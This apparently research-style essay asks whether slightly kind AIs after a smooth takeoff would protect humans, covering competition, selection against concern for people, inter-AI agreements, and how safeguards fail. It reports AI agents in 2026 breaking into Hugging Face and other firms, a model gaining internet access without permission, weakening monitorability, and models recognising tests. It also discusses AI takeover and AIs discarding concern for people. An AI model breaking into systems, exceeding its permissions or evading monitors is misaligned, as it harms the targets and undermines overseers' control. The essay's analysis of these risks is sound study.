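Races between AIs are a more serious problem for Arnold's scenario, because a delay that loses the economy as a whole almost nothing can still put one AI behind its rivals. Suppose two AI-run economies start out equal and both double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be about 6 percent smaller than the other from then on. It could lose much more if the delay lets its rival claim an asteroid first or win a war.

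Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. A smooth takeoff scenario assumes that no AI wins that quickly, so Christiano's worry applies to it better than Soares's reply does.

The race would endanger people only if protecting them were a large burden for each competitor and the competitors couldn't agree to share it. If they all paused for the same month, for example, none would fall behind. AIs might be much better than governments at making and checking such agreements, but they would have to do so before the damage was done. Slight concern for people might also not survive many generations of this competition.

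An AI that cares slightly about people might also neglect to protect them. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. Every employee of a construction firm might prefer not to destroy a pond with rare frogs in it, but the firm could still destroy it if nobody has the job of looking for frogs. AIs might be better at this, since they could assign a small part of a huge industry to the task. Greenblatt thinks neglect is plausible but unlikely. In a multipolar world, though, each AI could also leave the task to the others.

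Greenblatt estimates about a 20 percent chance that exceptions like these would override a slight motive to protect people. He puts the chance that AIs would have this motive at 85 percent, so people would have about a 70 percent chance of getting enough protection from industrial expansion. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that AIs would care much more, giving people a weight of over a thousandth, which would usually be enough to overcome the exceptions. His figures are for AIs that have already taken over, so they don't translate directly into odds for a smooth takeoff, where races and people's remaining power should count for more.

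### A player who needs the oil

Arnold uses an experience he had in the computer game *Factorio* to illustrate how a reluctant newcomer might come to want other people's land. The player crash-lands on a planet and has to build a rocket to get home. That takes mines, furnaces and power plants, and eventually machines that build more of them. The planet's natives look like giant insects, and pollution makes them attack.

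Arnold tried hard to be considerate. He looked for iron away from the natives' colonies and switched to solar power as soon as he could. When the only oil he could find was in the middle of a colony, he spent a long time searching until he found another field. But one of his iron mines was close to some native camps, and the attacks kept getting worse no matter how many defences he built.

By then his factories in the game had grown so large that he could easily have destroyed a camp. He noticed that he could justify it as mercy, since so many natives were dying in their attacks on his base. He didn't do it, but only because he got distracted and his character died. He came away with some sympathy for the people who ran the British Empire.

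The player wanted to remove the natives only because he wanted to go home, not out of hostility. The story also shows why early losses matter more than losses on an astronomical scale. The natives' share of the planet was small, but it included the oil he needed at that moment, and going elsewhere took him hours of play. A player who cared only a billionth as much about the natives as about the rocket would have taken the first oil field.

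However, a game is very weak evidence about AI. Its designers decided where to put the oil and made the natives attack polluters. The player can't negotiate with the natives or pay them rent, no court will punish him, and he knows nobody really dies. All this makes conquest tempting, so the game can't show how often real powers would give in to it. An AI could also get energy from space, while Arnold had only one planet to build on.

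*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* acknowledges that fiction differs from reality and turns to historical examples. European powers divided Africa with little regard for the people living there. Britain used its power to keep China from stopping the opium trade. The United States pushed Native Americans onto worse land as it spread across the continent. Once its control was secure, it returned some land, most of it poor.

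Arnold offers these cases only to show that beings with roughly human values can treat weaker groups terribly. They are all compatible with Christiano's view that people are slightly kind, because the colonists wanted the land immediately, and leaving it alone meant giving up far more than a billionth of their wealth. Native Americans survived, though in much smaller numbers, and most of what they got back came when the country could easily spare it.

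## Would competition among AIs wear away their concern for people?

Arnold grants that the first generations of AIs may be kind, but he worries about their successors. If AIs that spend nothing on people grow faster than those that spend something, they will eventually own nearly everything, even if no AI ever comes to care less about people.

Arnold's argument has four premises. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. At least one lineage is expansionist, and he thinks one is enough. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources. No authority or coalition is strong enough to set rules for everyone. If all four are true, he expects evolution to take over and favour whatever spreads best.

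AIs could lose their concern for people once people had nothing to offer them. In the same way, birds on islands without predators have often lost the ability to fly, because flight muscles take energy to maintain and no longer help the birds survive.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out a version of this argument for colonists spreading between the stars. In his model, a colony grows at one star and then launches "seeds" towards others, and the first seed to land at a star keeps it. If colonists at the front could keep their place and still multiply, some of them could launch their seeds a little sooner or send them a little further, accept heavier losses and pull ahead. Their descendants would then form the new front. The front keeps speeding up until, on average, only one seed from each colony there survives to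 found another. At that point, colonists at the front who spend anything on other goals fall behind.

The result doesn't depend on what the first colonists wanted, but Hanson lists several assumptions it does depend on. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on those values, and the colonization wave must travel long enough for selection to work. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems, since enforcement seems especially hard when seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

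The last assumption fits the solar system poorly. Light from the Sun reaches Neptune in about four hours, so an authority could see somebody seizing an asteroid and respond before they had built much there. The race to the stars also probably comes too late to affect Arnold's timetable. In two cases Hanson analyses, colonists do best to wait until growth at home slows down, which suggests that selection would favour colonists who stay in the solar system while economic growth is still speeding up. Arnold's conclusion therefore depends on competition much closer to Earth.

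Arnold also borrows Hanson's idea that people now live in a "dream time". For most of history, populations grew until most people lived near subsistence. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, and people have spent part of the surplus on things that don't help them compete, including care for outsiders. Arnold expects this surplus to disappear if AI lineages multiply as fast as their resources allow.

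Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that uncontrolled evolution among digital minds could eliminate much of what people value, such as play and enjoyment, and that preventing this would take a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection could start much earlier, as companies and armies choose AIs that compete well. Evolution needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread, and AI systems can have all three without reproducing as animals do.

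At first, people would do most of the selecting, so AIs would compete to please customers and commanders. That could favour manipulative AIs, but it would also favour AIs that people trust. The harsher selection that Arnold describes starts once AIs can gain resources without human approval.

### How fast selection would work

Suppose "careful" AIs spend part of their income on people, while "careless" AIs spend nothing on them and grow faster. If their growth rates differ by *d* per year, the ratio of careless to careful industry multiplies by e<sup>*dt*</sup> over *t* years, where e is about 2.718. If careless AIs start with a millionth of all industry, this ratio must rise about a millionfold before they own half. Since e<sup>13.8</sup> is about a million, this takes 13.8/*d* years.

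The table shows how the time depends on how much concern for people slows the careful AIs down. With a difference in growth rates of 0.5 a year, it takes 28 years, and with a difference of 0.1, it takes 138. A growth rate of 1 a year means industry doubles about every eight months.

| Reduction in growth from concern for people | Years to half, if careless AIs grow at a rate of 1 a year | Years to half, if careless AIs double every two years |
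|---|---|---|
| A half | 28 | 80 |
| A tenth | 138 | 400 |
| A hundredth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| A millionth | 14 million | 40 million |
| A billionth | 14 billion | 40 billion |

Selection is therefore strong only while concern for people slows an AI's growth substantially. For careless AIs to go from a millionth to half within Arnold's outer limit of 80 years, their growth rate would have to exceed that of caring AIs by at least 0.17 a year. If concern reduces the growth rate by only a billionth a year, the same rise would take about as long as the universe has existed, and wars, accidents and lucky discoveries would affect which lineages did well far more than concern would.

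The starting share of careless AIs has a fairly small effect on how long they need. Compared with a start at a millionth of the total, starting at a thousandth takes half as long, and starting at a billionth takes one and a half times as long. Arnold is right that a single expansionist lineage could be enough, provided it has a large advantage.

Software can spread much faster than factories, so AIs that share a fixed stock of chips might replace one another very quickly. If caring for people took a thousandth of an AI's resources, and AIs that didn't care gained the resulting advantage a thousand times a year, they would hold half the chips in 14 years. If caring took only a billionth, this would take 14 million years.

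The Sun's output also limits how far careless AIs can outgrow careful ones in physical industry. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output takes about 44 doublings. If concern for people slows careful AIs by a tenth, careless ones can double about 49 times while the careful ones double 44 times. Those five extra doublings would raise a careless share of one in a million to about 30 in a million. For that share to reach half before the Sun's output was fully in use, the careful AIs would have to grow nearly a third more slowly than the careless ones. These figures are the same whether a doubling takes two years or two weeks.

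Once all the solar system's energy is in use, a lineage there can grow only by using its energy better or taking some from others. If lineages can defend what they have, their shares change little and careful AIs keep theirs. If they can't, selection continues through conquest. Arnold thinks defenders may have the advantage for a while, but doubts they could hold out against whoever first claimed whole stars and galaxies.

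### When concern would be expensive

Sparing people might take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources over the very long run, but it could take much more in the early decades. The effect on competition also depends on whether the loss happens once or recurs. If an economy that doubles every year pauses for one month, it ends up about 6 percent smaller than a rival that didn't pause, but the percentage gap doesn't widen afterwards. If it pauses for a month every year, a rival that never pauses and starts with a millionth of the total would catch up in about 240 years.

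A limit on waste heat would give careless AIs a much larger advantage. Suppose the careful AIs stop expanding on Earth when their industry releases heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. One lineage, with a millionth as much industry, ignores the limit. After 20 doublings it releases as much heat as all the others together. After about three more, the total heat released reaches 10 percent of absorbed sunlight, enough for at least 6 degrees of warming. All these doublings take about 23 years if the lineage doubles every year, and 46 if it doubles every two years.

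Both figures are within Arnold's 10 to 80 years. But for most of that time, the careless lineage would be tiny compared with the others, which could see its power plants and would have ample opportunity to stop it. They would fail only if they couldn't act together or didn't care enough to.

The danger is greater if the careless lineage starts out large, for example because a major power runs it. If it releases half the heat when the others stop, it needs only a little over four doublings to bring the total to 10 percent. The others would then have between four and nine years to restrain a rival equal to them.

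War could make even a small disadvantage important. If the larger army always won, a careful lineage that was 6 percent smaller could lose everything at once, and the growth formula would greatly underestimate the danger. But luck and geography also decide wars, so a disadvantage of a billionth would almost never matter, though one of a few percent might.

In a LessWrong discussion of whether AIs would be slightly kind, one reader argued that selection wouldn't normally remove a small concern for people, because an AI could have it and still do whatever it needed to keep its power. But he accepted that an all-out race could greatly increase the resources needed to save people. If industry were about to boil the oceans, for example, people would need huge shelters, and an AI that gave them a millionth of its concern might not be willing to provide them. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would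 reach an agreement before that happened.

### Could AIs copy their aims exactly?

In living things, new variants arise through copying errors. A computer can avoid nearly all such errors by keeping several copies of a file and comparing them. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion, so a majority vote almost always recovers the original. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that AIs would therefore mutate far less than animals do. An AI that cared about people could pass that concern on unchanged, even to its billionth copy.

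Exact copying protects a lineage's aims but not its share of the economy. The growth formula works without mutation, because copying preserves careless AIs as faithfully as careful ones. If every AI cared equally about people from the start, selection would have no differences in concern to act on, but such uniformity is unlikely when rival companies and countries build AIs for different purposes.

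AIs would also have a strong reason not to copy themselves exactly, because a lineage that did so for ten years would have a ten-year-old design while its rivals had improved theirs. To keep up, an AI must build a more capable successor and make sure it has the same aims. This is the alignment problem with an AI in the developers' place, and Arnold assumes nobody has fully solved it. If an AI lineage redesigns itself every month, and each redesign has a 1 percent chance of destroying its concern for people, that concern has only about a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the risk per redesign is 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting ten years is 89 percent.

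Another participant in the LessWrong discussion expected AIs to deliberately remove their concern for people as a waste of resources. An AI that really cared about people would have a reason to refuse, because successors without that concern would do less of what it wanted. But it might agree if the alternative was to lose everything to rivals who cared even less. Arnold suggests that AIs might also care about people without minding whether their successors do. Such AIs would do nothing to stop the concern from fading.

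An AI's concern for people could change even without competition. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks an AI might start with something like human kindness but come to understand it very differently as it learned more. He compares this to a person from an earlier age who expects future civilisations to honour the gods in the sky. People today mostly ignore those gods because they no longer believe in them, and they don't feel they have abandoned any of their values. An AI might similarly decide that "what people want" was a confused idea, or that kindness didn't require special attention to the people who happened to be alive.

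Greenblatt finds this implausible for humans. He thinks that after reflection, most humans or aliens would still want to preserve existing beings who wished to go on living. Neither view has much evidence, since nobody has observed a mind reflecting for the equivalent of thousands of years. But if Habryka is right, an agreement to stop competing would not be enough to protect people.

### Competing first and being kind later

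AIs might not have to divert any resources to their values while they compete. Shulman imagines two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can keep the Locusts from taking nearly everything by also expanding at almost full speed and building happy worlds only when there is nothing left to claim.

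Until then, the Eudaimonians need to carry only instructions about what to do later. Shulman estimates that these might add a billionth to a probe's stored data and slow it down by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter much less than differences in the distances between stars.

The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the probes will run out of galaxies to claim before this tiny handicap can matter. If endless resources were within reach, the handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them.

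Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work if patient colonists controlled much of the frontier at the start, though he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience. Another commenter objected that Shulman assumes owners can defend what they claim. If they can't, they may have to keep spending everything on weapons and never get the chance to be kind.

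This strategy is much less reassuring for people already alive. An AI loses very little by waiting a billion years to build happy worlds, but people need food and cool oceans in the meantime. A patient AI might join the race on Earth and store scans of human brains to revive people afterwards. Arnold defines this kind of forced uploading as a bad outcome.

Patience could still indirectly help preserve AIs' concern for people. Eli Tyre, another contributor to the LessWrong discussion, thinks selection can favour either AIs whose values help them spread or AIs patient enough to spread regardless of their values. He expects the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people, so selection would act mainly on their values at first. The sooner patient AIs appear, the more of the original concern for people is likely to survive.

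### Would the greediest lineages keep spreading?

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that nothing can reproduce exponentially forever, because each new individual takes up space. A lineage that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Its growth rate after *t* years is 3/*t*, or 30 percent a year after ten years but only 3 percent after a hundred. If two lineages spread through separate regions and one is 10 percent faster, its territory stays about a third larger than the other's. But if they head for the same places, the faster one arrives first and can take them all, as in Hanson's model.

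The paper also models how cooperation and fairness could evolve under diminishing returns, when each additional resource is worth less than the one before. Suppose an AI values its holdings by their square root, so that 100 asteroids are worth 10 to it and 200 are worth about 14. If it bets its 100 asteroids on a fight with an equal rival, it has an even chance of ending up with 200 or none, which is worth about 7 on average, so it does better by not fighting.

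This reasoning gives AIs a motive to be fair to rivals who could beat them, but people may not be able to fight back. It also doesn't apply to a lineage that values its thousandth copy as much as its first, because that lineage would lose nothing on average by accepting an even fight. An expansionist AI would behave roughly this way.

Some astronomers have thought that selection would favour restraint. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations don't survive long after they develop apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to colonise the galaxy. He criticises astronomers for relying on intuition about how societies behave. Even if Sagan and Newman were right, a war that destroyed an aggressive AI lineage could easily kill the people living nearby.

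Human societies provide mixed evidence. Arnold mentions groups that try to have many children, such as the Hutterites, and acknowledges that they haven't come to dominate the wider culture, although he thinks this could change. One reason may be that even a fast-growing group takes a long time to become a large share of the population. By the growth formula, a group that starts at a thousandth of the population and grows 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else needs about 230 years to reach half. In that time, many of its descendants may leave, or the rest of society may change. AI lineages might multiply much faster and lose far fewer members to other ways of life.

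A commenter on Arnold's post pointed out that powerful countries became less willing to seize other people's land after they gave up their colonies. He took this as a sign that moral reflection can sometimes overcome the drive for resources. But many colonies fought for their independence, and two world wars had weakened the European empires, so reflection was only part of the reason. Decolonisation still shows that competition doesn't always make the strong greedier, at least over a few decades.

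### Agreements among AIs

According to Hanson (2008), which kinds of descendants prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little restraint. AIs might be able to coordinate much more widely.

Suppose three AIs control 50, 30 and 20 percent of industry. They could jointly build a new AI that divides all new resources in those proportions and stops any of them from taking more. Each would have to check that the new AI would do this, perhaps by inspecting its code. All three would save the resources they now use to compete. If the smallest of them cared about people, it could spend part of its share on them every year and still receive 20 percent of new resources.

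However, the AIs would have to agree on the proportions. A careless AI that expected to own nearly everything in 20 years would have little reason to accept 50 percent now. It might accept if it feared war, or if the careful AIs were strong enough to insist. Careful AIs would therefore have to act while they were still strong.

Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to make such agreements, because a ruinous race is bad for all of them. He thinks a slight concern for people could save humanity if at least some of the early AIs have it and AIs become good enough at coordinating before many generations of selection have removed it. The only alternative he mentions is a single AI gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, which a smooth takeoff rules out.

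Arnold accepts that superintelligences would probably see the danger, and that an agreement would be a solution. But he thinks they have to reach it while AIs that care about anything "subtle and interesting" are still strong enough to enforce it. If the AIs wait even a year, he warns, they might go through hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time, and the ones that emerge may no longer want an agreement.

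How urgent this is depends again on how much concern for people slows an AI's growth. Suppose careless AIs start with 1 percent of industry and their growth rate is higher by 0.5 a year. They would have about 11 percent after five years, 60 percent after ten and more than 99 percent after 20, so careful AIs would have less than a decade in which they could outvote or outfight the careless ones. If concern reduces growth by only a billionth, the careless share would still be 1 percent after 20 years, and careful AIs would not need to hurry.

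If AIs think fast enough to go through a thousand subjective years of evolution in one calendar year, they also have that much time to negotiate. Factories take much longer to build than agreements take to draft, so in a contest over physical industry, fast thinking should help negotiators more than expansionists. Arnold's warning is more convincing for software, where AIs can change and multiply as quickly as they negotiate.

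An agreement among AIs could also be bad for people. One of Tyre's readers suggested that a tiny concern for people might survive competition because it is too slight a disadvantage for selection to remove, whereas AIs that negotiated shared aims might remove it deliberately. Another reader replied that competing AIs could also remove it deliberately if they came to believe that only winning mattered. People would also have little influence over an agreement unless some of the AIs cared about them or people still had enough power to take part.

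The agreement would also have to bind newcomers. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a capable AI could start a lineage that ignored it, and with a large enough advantage, even one-millionth of the economy would be enough to start with. The parties would therefore have to keep finding and stopping such lineages for as long as anyone could create them.

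## Can imperfect safeguards hold for decades?

Agreements among AIs are only one kind of safeguard, and Arnold thinks only "perfect safeguards" would be safe enough. In the comments on *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he says they must be permanent, complex and embody a great deal of wisdom, and that people must build them before insufficiently friendly AIs control the solar system.

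Arnold thinks people need something very powerful. In a footnote, he compares it to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligence that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody is close to building that, so if Arnold is right, today's safeguards can only protect people temporarily.

### How small risks add up

Suppose safeguards have a 1 percent chance of failing irreversibly each year. Their chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 61 percent. If the yearly risk is 3 percent, that chance falls to 22 percent. The table also includes cases where the yearly risk falls or rises over time.

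| Yearly risk of irreversible failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 90% | 61% | 45% |
| 3 percent every year | 74% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 percent at first, halving every five years | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.1 percent at first, doubling every five years | 98% | under 0.1% | none |

The falling risk starts higher than any of the others, but after 50 years it is only about 1 in 20,000 a year and still shrinking, so people who have avoided an irreversible failure until then are almost safe. The chance, from the start, of never having such a failure is about 68 percent. It would be 84 percent if the risk halved every two years, and 47 percent if it halved every ten.

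Arnold is right that a constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure. But the risk doesn't have to be zero if people can keep reducing it fast enough. Temporary safeguards could substitute for a permanent one if people always replaced them with better ones in time. In the rising-risk case, people would probably feel safe after ten quiet years, but would almost certainly have lost everything within 50.

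Fast AIs make this harder. If each new generation of AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible failure, and one generation appears each year, people have a 99.5 percent chance of lasting 50 years. With a thousand generations a year, the kind of speed Arnold expects, the yearly risk is almost 10 percent and the chance of lasting 50 years is below 1 percent. People would have to make each generation a thousand times safer to stay as safe as before.

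### Failures that people can repair

The table counts only failures that nobody can undo. Suppose safeguards fail badly about once every five years, and people can repair 95 percent of the failures. The risk of an irreversible failure is then 1 percent a year. Over 50 years, people would face about ten bad failures and have a 61 percent chance of recovering from all of them. If they learned to repair 99 percent, that chance would rise to 90 percent, even if failures remained as common.

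So far, people have been able to recover when safeguards failed. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the attack did little tangible damage but that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more. They might take and keep control of large numbers of computers, or disrupt the digital infrastructure that other services need.

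Defenders are also getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a monitoring service has helped the British government cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in its computer systems from 50 days to eight. Officials also used advanced AI to find over 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. Faster repairs leave attackers less time to exploit an open weakness, but that gain would disappear if AI made attackers about six times as fast.

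People can fix a failure only while they can notice it and have the power to act. If a rogue AI copies itself to a few data centres, engineers may be able to find and delete the copies. If it runs the power grid or the army, people may not dare to switch it off. If voters and workers lose their influence slowly, there may be no incident to alert anyone.

### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it learned from the Hugging Face attack not to rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone. It also monitors models and tries to train them not to want to cause harm.

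Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 1 dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 1 percent of dangerous actions get past all three for the same reason, about 11 in 1,000 get through. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce that only to about 10.

Safeguards are likely to share weaknesses. Companies now commonly use one language model to monitor another. If both have learned from similar data, the monitor may overlook the mistakes the other model makes. Commercial pressure can also weaken every safeguard at once, because a company in a hurry may shorten tests, loosen monitoring and postpone security work.

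Having many developers also offers less protection than it might seem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at four rival companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its models broke into three organisations. In August, Meta said its AI had broken into another company during a security test. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. These companies have separate staff and models, but they were giving similar tests to similar systems.

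The public can also learn of failures late. Google disclosed its failure four months afterwards, following questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean that AIs have become more dangerous, that people are looking harder, or both.

### Is the risk rising or falling?

Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an irreversible failure, because none has happened. Even if the risk had been 16 percent a year, there would have been about a 50 percent chance of no failure in the four years from ChatGPT's release to the end of November 2026. The AIs of those years were also probably too weak to cause one. A more useful question is whether safeguards are improving faster than the systems they have to restrain.

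Companies did become more careful during 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September after one of them gained internet access without permission. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

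OpenAI then changed its rules. It now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal work in which models use tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help make future models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and has dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, which the company may extend in January.

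These measures take time and money, so they are more than public relations. But the companies adopted them voluntarily and could abandon them if a rival pulled ahead.

The evidence from outside the companies is worse. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models before release. Its researchers tracked how well monitors could catch AI agents doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that capabilities have also advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This fits Bengio and colleagues'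 finding that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Outside testing is fragile. The British institute gets its access to models through voluntary agreements, and reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he warned, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" can't count on any arrangement being permanent.

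Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Trump described it as a way for companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says the accord encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could make a real difference if they can publish what they find, but no company has to let them in.

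Safeguards are therefore improving, but the AIs they restrain seem to be improving faster. The yearly risk is probably rising, though from a level that may be very low. This judgement covers only one unusual year, and people often tighten safety rules after accidents. But to match the falling risk in the table, they would have to halve the risk every five years while AI became far more capable.

### Muddling through

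The commenter who compared AI to the steam engine would rather correct mistakes one at a time, because nobody has described a plausible way for an all-powerful safeguard to produce a good future either. Building one now would also give control to the people who hold power today, whom the commenter calls "extraordinarily cruel and unenlightened".

Arnold accepts that planning far ahead often goes badly. His examples include the invention of communism, environmentalists who blocked nuclear power, and the cotton gin, which he believes was meant to make slavery less harsh but greatly increased it. But he thinks that someone who saw the first steam train should at least have realised that everything was about to change.

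The steam engine is an encouraging precedent in one respect. Nobody in 1712 could have designed the factory laws of later centuries, but reformers worked them out after seeing what factories did to people. They could do so because the engines had no influence over parliament, although their owners did. People would have much less chance to correct mistakes with AI if the systems causing the harm also advised ministers, ran the police and earned most of the state's revenue.

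Muddling through is therefore most promising early on, while failures are small and people can still switch AI systems off. Amodei thinks companies can improve one another's safeguards through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If this works, competition could reduce the risk without anyone designing a complete solution.

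Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, makes other companies race too. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. A company can copy a rival's good practices and still be unprepared for a danger that no company knows how to handle.

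### Slowing down

Amodei now also wants companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities should improve slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because it would delay great benefits and he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. One of Arnold's commenters would prefer a halt, comparing superintelligence to a terminal cancer, and thinks every year without it gives people another year of life.

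Slowing down helps only if most of the danger comes from new advances. Suppose developers have ten major advances left to make. If they make one a year, each has a 3 percent chance of causing an irreversible failure. If they spend two years on each, that chance falls to 1 percent. Reckless rivals and AIs already in use add a 1 percent chance of such a failure each year. Going slowly then raises the chance of getting through all ten advances safely from 67 to 74 percent. But if those other dangers add 3 percent a year, going slowly lowers it from 54 to 49 percent, because people face them for ten more years.

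A pause by one careful company could therefore do little good, or even some harm, if careless companies kept going. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

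Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggest measuring capability largely by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting models reason step by step.

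Amodei would rely on law instead. He wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block the training or release of a dangerous model. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successor. A national law would cover companies that don't volunteer, but not developers in other countries. He therefore also wants the United States to coordinate with China, though he recognises that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement.

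Both companies have an interest in rules that also slow their rivals. The case for such rules doesn't depend on the companies' motives, but those motives are a reason to let someone else decide what counts as safe. Even a well-enforced delay only postpones the danger unless people use the time to make later systems safer.

### Using AI to solve alignment

People could use the extra time to have AIs do alignment research. In a reply to a commenter, Arnold describes how developers might start by building a moderately capable AI that is roughly aligned and accepts correction, then asking it to help make itself more aligned. He thinks this could work if they manage to build such an AI, but they would then have to put lasting safeguards in place quickly, before less friendly AIs gained too much power.

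The commenter doubted that an AI with ordinary human morals would want to improve itself. Billionaires can already commit to doing good by giving away most of their money, but few do, and the commenter expects AIs to keep promising to reform later. Arnold replied that AIs would be far better than billionaires at changing themselves, but that doesn't show they would want to. However, developers can train an AI to do research whether or not it would have volunteered, which they can't do with a billionaire.

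A harder problem is knowing whether the research is sound. If an AI proposes a new way of training its successor and people can't follow the reasoning, they may ask a second AI to check it. That helps only if the second AI doesn't share the first one's faults. The decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues found is especially bad for this plan, because people would depend on monitoring most when the AIs were doing work that people couldn't do themselves.

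The same AIs could also speed up research on capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so a new model could apparently begin safety work at once. But the two kinds of research overlap, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually a more useful product. If alignment research advances capabilities as much as it advances safety, people are no better prepared for each new system than before.

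If it succeeded, the plan could still change the situation more than any other proposed, because it is the only one that could bring the yearly risk close to zero without permanently restricting AI.

### One lasting authority

Every account Arnold has seen of how to avoid a bad future for long involves something "pretty godlike". This authority would have to be, and remain, stronger than every AI that might try to spread without limit. It would also need the judgement to tell such AIs apart from strange new ways of life that it should leave alone, some of which might be inhuman or somewhat expansionist themselves.

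Hanson objects that this would take an absurd amount of power and could bring stagnation. Arnold recalls Hanson asking people who want to prevent such a future whether they oppose all change. One reader replied that change would only have to slow down a lot, which might be acceptable if life was already very good. The authority could also let people try new ways of life in digital worlds before allowing them in the physical one. Arnold agrees that the power needed is extreme, and says this is why the problem is hard.

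Tyranny is a more immediate danger than stagnation. Another commenter asked how people could enforce any bargain after permanently giving away all their power. Amodei has said that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he names AI companies as the next source of risk, because they control huge data centres and can influence millions of users. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman has warned of two very bad outcomes: people losing control of the future to AI, and a single person or company gaining too much power. A single authority meant to prevent the first outcome could easily bring about the second.

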